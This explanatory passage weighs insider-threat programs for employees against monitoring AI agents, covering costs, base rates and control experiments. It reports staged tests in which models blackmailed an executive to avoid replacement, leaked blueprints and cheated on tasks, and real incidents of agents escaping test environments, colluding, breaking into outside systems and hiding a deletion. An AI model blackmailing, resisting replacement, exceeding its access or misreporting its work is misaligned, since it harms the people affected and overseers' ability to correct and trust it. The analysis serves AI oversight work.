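Researchers have tried to get around the problem by comparing software with expert opinion. In one study that Greitzer and Ferryman describe, ten experts rated the risk in 24 invented cases and agreed fairly well with one another. A statistical model accounted for 60% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 26% for a simple count of warning signs. This shows that software can imitate experts' judgments, but it doesn't show whether those judgments are right.

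Another method is to plant known cases in real data. Greitzer and Ferryman report a test on emails from 167 people, to which researchers added writing by six notorious figures, including Aldrich Ames, Adolf Hitler and Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780. Software that looked for personality traits in word use ranked all six highest for neuroticism. Greitzer and Ferryman concede that the planted texts differed from the emails in format and period, so the six might well have stood out regardless of personality.

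Most programs measure their own activity instead. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019) lists possible measures such as cases opened, investigations completed and documents recovered. A rise in cases could mean that the program is finding more threats or producing more false alarms. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), from INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, says that "magic metrics" do not exist and that no program can prove how many incidents it prevented. In INSA's informal survey of people who work on these programs, only 32% said they could tell whether their own program was effective.

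Surveys of what insiders cost organisations are even weaker evidence. They often come from companies that sell security products, and they depend on what organisations notice and choose to report. The figures also vary enormously with the cases they include. Reidy's slides put the average cost at $412,000 per incident, based on industry surveys and reports, but the average loss at $472 million for cases that led to espionage convictions, more than a thousand times as much. Neither figure measures how much an insider-threat program would save a company.

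Luckey and colleagues recommend that the US government use the most thorough vetting available, and they think continuous evaluation could eventually cost less than the old system. But they found that the effectiveness of continuous evaluation was still unclear, since most results weren't public. They also found that most behavioural methods had little or no baseline data. Their recommendation rests mainly on the damage insiders can do and on the reasonable idea that recent information is better than old. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI, and add that organisations tend to underestimate the problem because the best insiders stay hidden.

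This thin record doesn't show that the programs fail, because a program that deters many people could leave the same record as one that deters nobody. But a company can't justify monitoring its agents by saying that monitoring is proven to work on employees. If the programs succeed mainly through deterrence, the approach Reidy recommends, much of that success may not carry over to agents, which have no career or freedom to lose.

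### What changes when the insider is a model

Martin and Mercer think that most personnel measures have a rough equivalent for AI. Vetting becomes testing before deployment and a review of the model's training data and its developer's published documentation. Continuous evaluation becomes repeated testing. In place of reports by colleagues, they suggest that models from different suppliers could check one another's output. This would work only if the models made sufficiently different mistakes, which a company can't take for granted.

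A company can log everything an agent does through its tools, but someone still has to find the important entries. By the seventh year of the FBI's program, its monitoring data had grown from half a terabyte to about 2,000 terabytes. Reidy advised concentrating on personnel information and on records of data entering or leaving the organisation. A company monitoring an agent could similarly start with the task it assigned and whatever the agent sent out or changed. Software can read far more of the log than people can, and OpenAI already uses software to monitor its own agents.

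Learning what is normal also takes less time for an AI agent than for a person. Reidy recommends collecting at least six months of data on a person before looking for anomalies. A hundred copies of an agent produce six months of working days in less than two days. However, an agent that does many kinds of work has no single normal pattern, so the monitor needs to compare each session with others of the same kind.

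Repeatable tests solve part of the problem Greitzer and Ferryman describe. A company can instruct copies of its agent to attempt a thousand thefts of fake data and count how many the monitor catches, which it can't do with a loyal accountant. These planted cases would resemble real thefts much more closely than Benedict Arnold's letters resemble office email. But an agent instructed to steal may not do it the way a misaligned agent would.

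The largest difference between employees and a model is in the base rate, because the model's copies share the same weights. Ten thieves among 100,000 employees usually have separate reasons for stealing. If one model runs 100,000 sessions, deliberate harm is likely to be either rare in all its copies or common in all of them.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is misaligned in a way that makes it do harm in 1% of sessions, and a 99% chance that it never does deliberate harm. On average that comes to 10 harmful sessions in 100,000, the same base rate as before. But the company will never see 10. With the same monitor, it will see one of these two results:

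| | Sound model (99% likely) | Misaligned model (1% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 0 | 1,000 |
| Real alerts | 0 | 900 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 990 |
| Alerts that are real | 0% | 48% |

The company can find out whether the model is misaligned by checking a small sample of alerts. Suppose a reviewer who can recognise a real case examines ten alerts chosen at random, which takes two and a half hours. If the model were misaligned, the chance that all ten were false alarms would be less than 0.2%. Checking ten alerts about employees would give the company information about at most ten people.

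This works only if a misaligned model misbehaves fairly often. If it does harm in only one session out of 100,000, perhaps when it comes across an especially valuable key, a sample of ten would almost certainly miss it. Even a monitor that catches 90% of thefts by people could also miss all 1,000 harmful sessions, because if the model has learned one way of stealing that the monitor can't recognise, every copy may use it.

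One confirmed case of misalignment is therefore evidence about every copy of the model, but the company first has to confirm the cause. Suppose hijackings by outsiders look the same as misalignment and happen once in 100,000 sessions. If the company examines one random session and finds harm, the probability that the model is misaligned rises from 1% to about 91%. If it has thoroughly examined all 100,000 sessions and found only one case, a hijacking is a far more likely cause, because a misaligned model would have produced about a thousand cases. The company therefore needs to record how many sessions it searched as well as what it found.

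The company can then rerun the same situation, which no investigator can do with an employee. It would give fresh copies the same task and files a thousand times, with fake credentials in place of real ones, and then repeat the test without the web page or software notes that might have contained a planted instruction. If the harm disappears, the page or notes probably caused it, and the company should look for other copies that read them. If the harm continues, the fault could be in the weights or in the company's instructions to the agent, so it should vary those too. Until it knows the cause, it makes sense to restrict every copy with similar access.

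A good record also counts only until the model is changed. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may test an upgrade less carefully than they tested the original, even though new training can change how a model behaves. Unlike an employee with a clean ten-year record, an agent may keep the same name, account and permissions but have different weights after an upgrade. The company then has to repeat the tests before it can rely on the old results.

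## What the precautions cost in work, money and trust

Nearly every precaution takes time, including retesting a model after each upgrade, and some also stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Before a company can weigh the precautions against the harm they prevent, it needs rough estimates of the work lost when legitimate requests are denied, the reviewers' time, delays, the computing used for monitoring, and setup and upkeep.

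### One day's costs

In an illustrative example, a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day worth $20 each, or $20,000 in total. Its safeguards wrongly stop 5% of the tasks, which loses $1,000. People review 10% of the tasks for six minutes each, which takes ten hours and costs another $1,000 at $100 an hour. Monitoring costs ten cents a task, or $100. The total is $2,100 a day, or 10.5% of the value of the work, not counting the costs of delay and setup.

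For N tasks worth v each, the daily cost is

N × (d × v + r × t × w + m) + delay + setup and upkeep

where d is the share of tasks that false denials stop, r the share that people review, t the hours per review, w the hourly cost of a reviewer and m the cost of monitoring one task.

Setup might take two engineers three months, or about 1,000 hours. That would cost $100,000, or $400 a day over the 250 working days of the first year. Four hours of upkeep a week would add $80 a day. The total of $480 a day doesn't depend much on how many tasks the agents do, so small companies pay proportionally more. It is 2.4% of the value of the agents' work at 1,000 tasks a day, but 24% at 100 tasks a day. Upkeep can also be unpleasant. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described to Anthropic a tedious cycle of writing lists of approved commands by hand and watching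 the system reject combinations of them.

The 5% is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic's automated approver wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but a task contains many actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a task of n actions meets at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, or about 5% for 13 actions and 33% for 100. According to Anthropic, Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user, so a block doesn't always end the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. A company should therefore count the tasks that fail or need rescuing, not the blocks. Stricter designs can lose far more than 5%. CaMeL's average loss of 21.6 percentage points on industrial-maintenance tasks would cost about $4,300 a day here.

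The 0.4% also comes from ordinary use. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that varied how clear the prompts were, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The approver blocked 22 of the 111 actions it should have allowed, or 19.8%, and missed 115 of the 142 it should have stopped. A company whose engineers write vague requests may therefore lose more work and get less protection.

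Developers can reduce false denials by accepting more misses. Anthropic's approver has two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which Claude had gone too far. Adding the slower check lowered the rate of wrong flags to 0.4% but raised the rate of misses to 17%.

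### When agents speed up and reviewers do not

If the agents do ten times as many tasks and the company hires ten times as many reviewers, the precautions still cost 10.5% of the value. If the company hires no more reviewers, delay grows fastest.

Suppose the company has two reviewers who each work eight hours a day and handle half the requests. When a reviewer is busy for a share u of the day, a request waits an average of t × u / (1 − u) before its review starts. This standard queueing formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that reviews vary widely in length. The last column assumes that each hour a task waits costs $5.

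| Tasks a day | Hours of review | Reviewers' time in use | Average wait | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 62.5% | 10 minutes | $83 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 75% | 18 minutes | $180 |
| 1,400 | 14 | 87.5% | 42 minutes | $490 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 94% | 90 minutes | $1,125 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When the workload grows from 1,000 to 1,500 tasks a day, the cost of delay rises more than thirteenfold, while the other daily costs rise by half. At 2,000 tasks, the agents send 200 requests a day to reviewers who can handle 160. After a month of 20 working days, 800 requests are waiting, a full week's work for the reviewers. The company then has to hire another reviewer or weaken the protection by reviewing fewer tasks or letting the reviewers skim.

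Review also becomes relatively more expensive if agents make the work cheaper. If the value of a task fell from $20 to $2, the same false denials would cost $100, but the reviewers would still cost $1,000 and the monitoring $100. The precautions would use up 60% of the tasks' total value.

Recent figures on how much review slows agents come mostly from Anthropic, which sells both the agent and the automated approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users can't start a large task and walk away when Claude Code asks before every file change and command. Anthropic later reported that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated approval than under the previous default. The gain in submitted code was much smaller, about 25%.

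Nuro, a self-driving company and Anthropic customer, had already begun building a substitute for manual approval. Its prototype used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Human review hinders overnight jobs the most, and even with this prototype the reviewer would be asleep for most of the run. A Nuro engineer later ran one such job under automated approval from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three proposed code changes.

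### How much effort people will spend on security

Employees have had to work around security rules for much longer than agents have. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies. Whether they followed a rule depended largely on the burden and benefit they personally expected from complying. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls off. A company that adds a tedious rule of little value may therefore lose compliance with a more important one.

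Seventeen interviews can't show how large this budget is. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) gives a fuller picture from 118 interviews at one multinational company. Forty-seven people said security slowed them down, and 53 said it sometimes blocked their work. Forty-three had turned to practices the company didn't approve. One asked outsiders to rename files so they would get past the filter. Another carried two laptops because neither allowed everything the job required.

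Of these 118 employees, 108 took active steps to protect information, and many of their workarounds were attempts to keep it secure. One moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted the copy, admitting that this wasn't perfect but was quicker and easier than following the policy. The interviewees had answered a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about the subject than their colleagues did. The interviewers didn't ask anyone to confess to breaking rules, so the true number of workarounds may be higher.

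Thirteen interviewees described people using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long to arrive. In one case, a new team member got access after about four months, when he was about to leave. The company had spent money on an access process that caused delays, and it still had logs that attributed actions to the wrong person, which the process should have prevented. Kirlappos and colleagues add that widespread rule-breaking creates noise that hides the signs of an attack. This noise also means more false alarms for a monitoring team.

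Other research supports the explanation but doesn't measure the losses well. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking the rules, again shows a prominent conflict between security and productive work. The figures for lost time come mainly from companies that sell remedies. Security Magazine's *20% of workers don't follow company security policies all the time* (2020) reports a survey by the password company 1Password, according to which IT staff spend 21 days a year on chores such as resetting passwords. That would be roughly 9% of their working time. *Ineffective Security Hampering Employee Productivity* (Eddy, 2015) describes a survey of 460 IT professionals and 301 other employees by the computer maker Dell, which also concluded that access controls reduce productivity and lead to risky workarounds.

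Engineers are now doing the same with agents. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had practically the same effect. A typical rule of this kind allows every Python program, and a Python program can delete files as easily as a direct command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company in this position still pays for the approval system, and its engineers are still interrupted, but the riskiest commands may be running without review.

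Kirlappos and colleagues recommend treating workarounds as evidence about which rules don't fit the work. They also warn that a lack of complaints doesn't mean a rule is working. With agents, the company can check its logs for the commands engineers most often exempt, then build safe versions of them or give the agent a sealed workspace to run them in.

### Experiments on control and distrust

Control may also reduce people's effort by offending them. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) with a game between an employer and a worker. The employer first decides whether to set a minimum amount of work. The worker then chooses how much to do for the employer, at some personal cost. Most workers did less when the employer set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

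The employer's payoff didn't consistently rise or fall as control became stricter. In an invented example, half the workers would freely give 40 units and the other half nothing, so the employer gets 20 on average. A minimum of 10 forces the selfish half to give 10, but if the generous half take offence and cut their contribution to 20, the average falls to 15. A minimum of 30 raises the average to at least 30. Mild control is the worst choice here because it causes offence without compelling much work.

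The effect is better supported as a psychological finding than as a practical warning. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the weaker forms of control four times with 476 students. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to undermine the benefit of control. In a further test, 228 students received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People may react more strongly to distrust when doing so doesn't affect their pay. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, records the outcome as "mixed". Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for the effect outside the laboratory.

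A large trial at a German bakery chain with 145 shops did find that removing control could help (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024, *Is This Really Kneaded?*). Staff had to fill in many checklists, which even asked whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked staff which checklists took the most time for the least benefit, and the company then dropped two of them in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose by 2.7%, and far fewer shop managers left. Food waste and theft, which the company measures together, didn't increase, and neither did the problems that undercover shoppers reported.

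Dropping the checklists raised sales by 5% in shops where regional managers had predicted it would work, but brought no benefit in the others. Friebel and colleagues think the improvement came from greater trust and commitment, since having more time to sell didn't seem to help. Unskilled workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because the checklists had helped them. Afterwards the company abolished one of the two checklists everywhere but brought back the other, which helped shifts coordinate.

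They express the value of removing a checklist as

c + θ − m × p × k

Here c is the direct cost of filling in the checklist, and θ is the indirect cost of the resentment it causes. A problem occurs with probability p and costs k, and the checklist solves it with probability m. In an invented example, a problem that costs $5,000 has a 1% chance of occurring on any day, and the checklist solves half of such problems, so it saves an average of $25 a day. If the checklist takes $10 of staff time a day and causes no resentment, the shop should keep it. If resentment costs another $20 a day, the shop should drop it.

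Not all control has this effect. Friebel and colleagues cite several trials in which monitoring improved work, including a call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002) in which staff made fewer suspicious calls when the company said it would check more of them. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of people. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with behaviour that harms the employer.

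A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people, so monitoring doesn't seem to make most employees miserable. But on average it didn't improve performance, which is how companies often justify it. The link with harmful behaviour is harder to interpret, because some employers may have started monitoring after their staff misbehaved. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects on satisfaction, stress and performance in real jobs.

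### Whether distrust affects a model

None of these experiments gives a company a value of θ for its AI agent. The workers in Falk and Kosfeld's game knew that another person had chosen to restrict them, and they gave up something of their own whenever they did more for that person. An agent has no wages to weigh against its effort, and if its credential doesn't cover the payment system, it may never learn that the system exists.

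Setting θ at zero would be just as hasty. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories of resentful employees, so a prompt full of warnings and accusations might lead some models to do worse work. The company can test this cheaply by giving the same 500 tasks to copies of its agent with no notice of monitoring, with a neutral notice and with a suspicious one, and having graders score the results without knowing which was which. If the suspicious notice lowered quality, the company could reword or remove it and keep the monitoring, whereas a bakery can't so easily hide a checklist from the employee who fills it in.

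The people who work with the agent will react to its restrictions too. An engineer who has to justify every request for access, or who spends the afternoon approving commands, may well feel what the bakery staff felt, so the evidence on employees applies directly to reviewers and engineers. Friebel and colleagues' method of asking which safeguards take the most time for the least benefit, and looking at those first, would also suit them.

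### What the same precautions save

A company can weigh these costs against the accidents and attacks that the precautions prevent. Anthropic describes three incidents that its automated approver stopped inside the company. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

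Anthropic gives no money value for any of the three, and the savings could differ enormously. Losing ten hours of work on 500 GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost $15,000, only about a week of the example's $2,100 a day. A confidential report posted on a public site could cost far more, and nobody can reliably take it back. All three look like mistakes or overeagerness, so such a safeguard can help a company even if its model never turns against it.

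The benefit of a safeguard against hijacking depends on how easily outsiders can hijack the model without it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents. With no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated approval reduced Anthropic's rate to zero, and OpenAI's equivalent reduced its rate to 5.83%. The safeguard prevented about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts for OpenAI's model and fewer than one per 1,000 for Anthropic's. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its approver. The attacks came from a fixed set, so a determined attacker might do better against either company's models.

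Precautions can also make it possible to use an agent at all. Nuro's engineers disliked approving every command, but the company considered it too dangerous, for legal and security reasons, to let them turn the checks off. Without an acceptable safeguard, it would have had to give up the overnight jobs. Such a company wouldn't have allowed an unrestricted agent, so comparing the restricted agent with an unrestricted one overstates what the precautions cost. In the example, the restricted agent brings in $17,900 a day, and the realistic alternative may be a slower agent or none.

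### Competitive pressure

Even a company that would save money by taking precautions may feel pressure to drop them. In the example, suppose running the agents costs $17,000 a day, and the company's daily profit is $3,000 without precautions and $900 with them. A rival that takes no precautions could cut its prices by 5% and still make $2,000 a day. If the careful company matched the cut, it would lose about $50 a day.

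Suppose the precautions prevent an incident that would cost $5 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening on any working day. They save $5,000 a day on average, more than twice their cost. But the careless rival has a 78% chance of getting through a year without an incident, and a 47% chance of getting through three. Until an incident happens, it looks like the better-run business. Its managers may have left by then, and if the incident exposes customers' data, the customers will bear part of the loss.

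Kirlappos and colleagues found that company managers tolerated or even encouraged workarounds, because they and their staff were accountable for productivity. An engineer who turns off an agent's permission checks gets the finished work sooner, but the whole company shares the risk. Before Gusto, a business software company, adopted automated approval, pressure for productivity was pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks entirely.

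If a company dropped a safeguard against a rare disaster in half its teams and waited to see whether anything went wrong, the safeguard would nearly always look useless, because most teams would have no disaster either way. The bakery could learn from this kind of trial because food waste and theft happen all the time. The company would learn more by planting fake attacks in both groups of teams.

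Pressure from competitors weakens if every company has to take the same precautions, either because the law requires them or because customers and insurers insist on them. It also weakens if the precautions become cheaper. Suppliers compete on convenience, which gives them a reason to make their safeguards less annoying but also a reason to leave them out. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that automated approval would become the default for most of its Claude Code subscribers, and at the same time stopped charging them for the computing that automated approval uses.

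## How models have behaved when given real access

Before paying for these precautions, a company will want to know what models have done when they had the chance to misbehave. If the coding agent breaks into a server, what that shows depends on the circumstances. If an engineer told it to break in as a test, it shows that the agent has the skill. If researchers invented a story in which breaking in was the only way to finish a job, it shows that the agent is willing to do so under that kind of pressure. If the agent was only supposed to fix a login test, the break-in is a real incident, which is the best evidence of how the company's agents behave in practice.

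In 2026 these kinds of evidence became harder to separate, because the most serious incidents began as tests of skill.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

The best-known staged test is described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of "Alex", an email agent at an invented company. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving away from that goal, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex later that day with a system with the opposite goal. They also revealed that Johnson was having an affair. Alex could threaten to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement.

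In another scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival company wrote to ask for confidential blueprints. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times per model. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which they did harm.

| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goals only |
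|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |

Nobody instructed the models to blackmail or leak. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the only remaining misconduct was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick.

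A model's behavior in one scenario is a poor guide to its behavior in another. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone when it faced only replacement, but in a different scenario it leaked the blueprints to a stranger almost every time. A company that vetted it with the replacement scenario alone would have cleared it without discovering the leaks.

Critics usually object that the setting forced the choice, and Anthropic did design it that way. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. Anthropic's researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The 96% rate therefore comes from a situation chosen because it produces blackmail, and it can't be used to estimate how often a real email agent would try it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

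The objection that these circumstances are unlikely is weaker when an attacker can arrange them. The models had no evidence that the request for blueprints was genuine, and a fraudster could easily write a similar one.

It is also unclear whether the models believed the story. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 324 of 500 runs it wrote that it was in a test, and it blackmailed in about 21 of those. In the 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, it blackmailed in about 59. Tests may therefore understate what a model would do in a real situation. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and the model may have been more likely to take the story seriously in runs where it was already leaning towards blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

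The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, but leaking fell only from 96% to 75%, so a company could hardly rely on such instructions to protect blueprints.

### Newer staged tests

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic says it has completely removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models. Anthropic traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. A good score on this scenario is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic published the scenario's code and developers have had plenty of time to train against it.

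Researchers have since found other misconduct. A 2026 follow-up by Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act on their behalf. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a staged case in which Anthropic was about to release a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, but a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed and rejected the evidence. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing.

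Many people would sympathise with Claude in that case, and some would want a human employee to do the same. But the company still has an agent that keeps acting on its own judgement after the person in charge has told it to stop. The agent will be just as persistent if it has misread the evidence or an attacker has forged it.

Tests for cheating are probably more relevant to an ordinary employer than tests for blackmail. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte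 file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer's name isn't a reliable guide to how often a model cheats. Among Google's newer models, Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A company could multiply the rate of cheating it sees just by switching to another model from the same supplier.

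If a company's agents submitted 2,000 changes a day and cheated at these rates, the best model would produce 16 dishonest changes a day and the worst 1,256. Real figures would probably be lower, because a test of cheating has to give models a chance to cheat, and many real jobs don't. Still, even the best model's rate is too high for a company to trust its agents when they report that the tests passed.

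The problem extends beyond one company's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. This also weakens the evidence about models' skill, because a model that passes a hard test may have found a way around the problem instead of solving it.

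### What monitoring of everyday work has found

Misconduct seems far rarer in everyday work than in staged tests. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. It said the agents had sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, but that it had found no sabotage or scheming.

Anthropic saw similar results when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model released only to selected organisations. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's published findings, the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in less than 0.0002%. Anthropic found no openly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception.

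An agent produces many outputs in a single job, so even a low rate can mean many cases. If a company's agents produced a million outputs a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases a day of an agent getting around a restriction. The rates also include only the cases that the monitors recognised. The figures are convincing evidence that open misconduct is rare, but much weaker evidence about a model that conceals what it does.

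### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). The models were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

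Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Instead, agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, got online and searched for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Separately, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

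The known damage was small. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company still had to replace credentials, tighten its controls and bring in outside investigators. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

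At OpenAI, as at Fort Hood, the people who saw a warning weren't the ones who could have acted on it. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and an internal team saw signs of this within days. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, the security team opened an investigation, but its leaders didn't know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and allowed the evaluations to resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised access and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

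OpenAI identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed: the agents cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted goals from one another. The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents' training had sometimes rewarded complicated cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made them more likely to cheat in the test.

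Any company that uses one copy of a model to approve another's work should worry about how the agents influenced one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent belonged to the same group and had no authority to approve anything, so the action had a second party's approval only in form.

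OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. Its software for monitoring models' reasoning covered most of its internal coding agents but wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a later experiment, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to compromise systems in this test more than 100-fold.

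Both findings suggest that precautions work, but both came after OpenAI had seen the misconduct and used what it learned to improve its monitors. Those monitors may still miss misconduct that looks different.

OpenAI's response closely resembles an insider-threat program. The company is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken.

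OpenAI paused a form of training for the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company gave no total cost for these measures but reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost and delay came from repairing the damage, and some from precautions that OpenAI could have taken earlier.

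### Claude's break-ins during security tests

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left Claude online.

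Claude therefore had some excuse for treating real computers as part of an exercise, but not a complete one. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of causing real harm and still took offensive actions.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these incidents. It found the fourth only while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, although the reviewer was also a Claude model and may have the same blind spots as the models it reviewed.

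The UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in tests that asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in AISI's security tests at the time, but no longer is.

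The rate of 9 in 43 is much higher than any seen in everyday work, and it would be a mistake to apply it there, because the model was running without its normal safeguards on a hacking task. The result does show how little separates a test of skill from misconduct. Attacking a stranger's network takes the same skill as attacking the practice network, so whether the agent stays within the test depends on its judgement and on the network connection.

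Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers both the company's own incidents and AISI's. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It has since added software that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. Anthropic says that when the software flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

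### Claude on real websites

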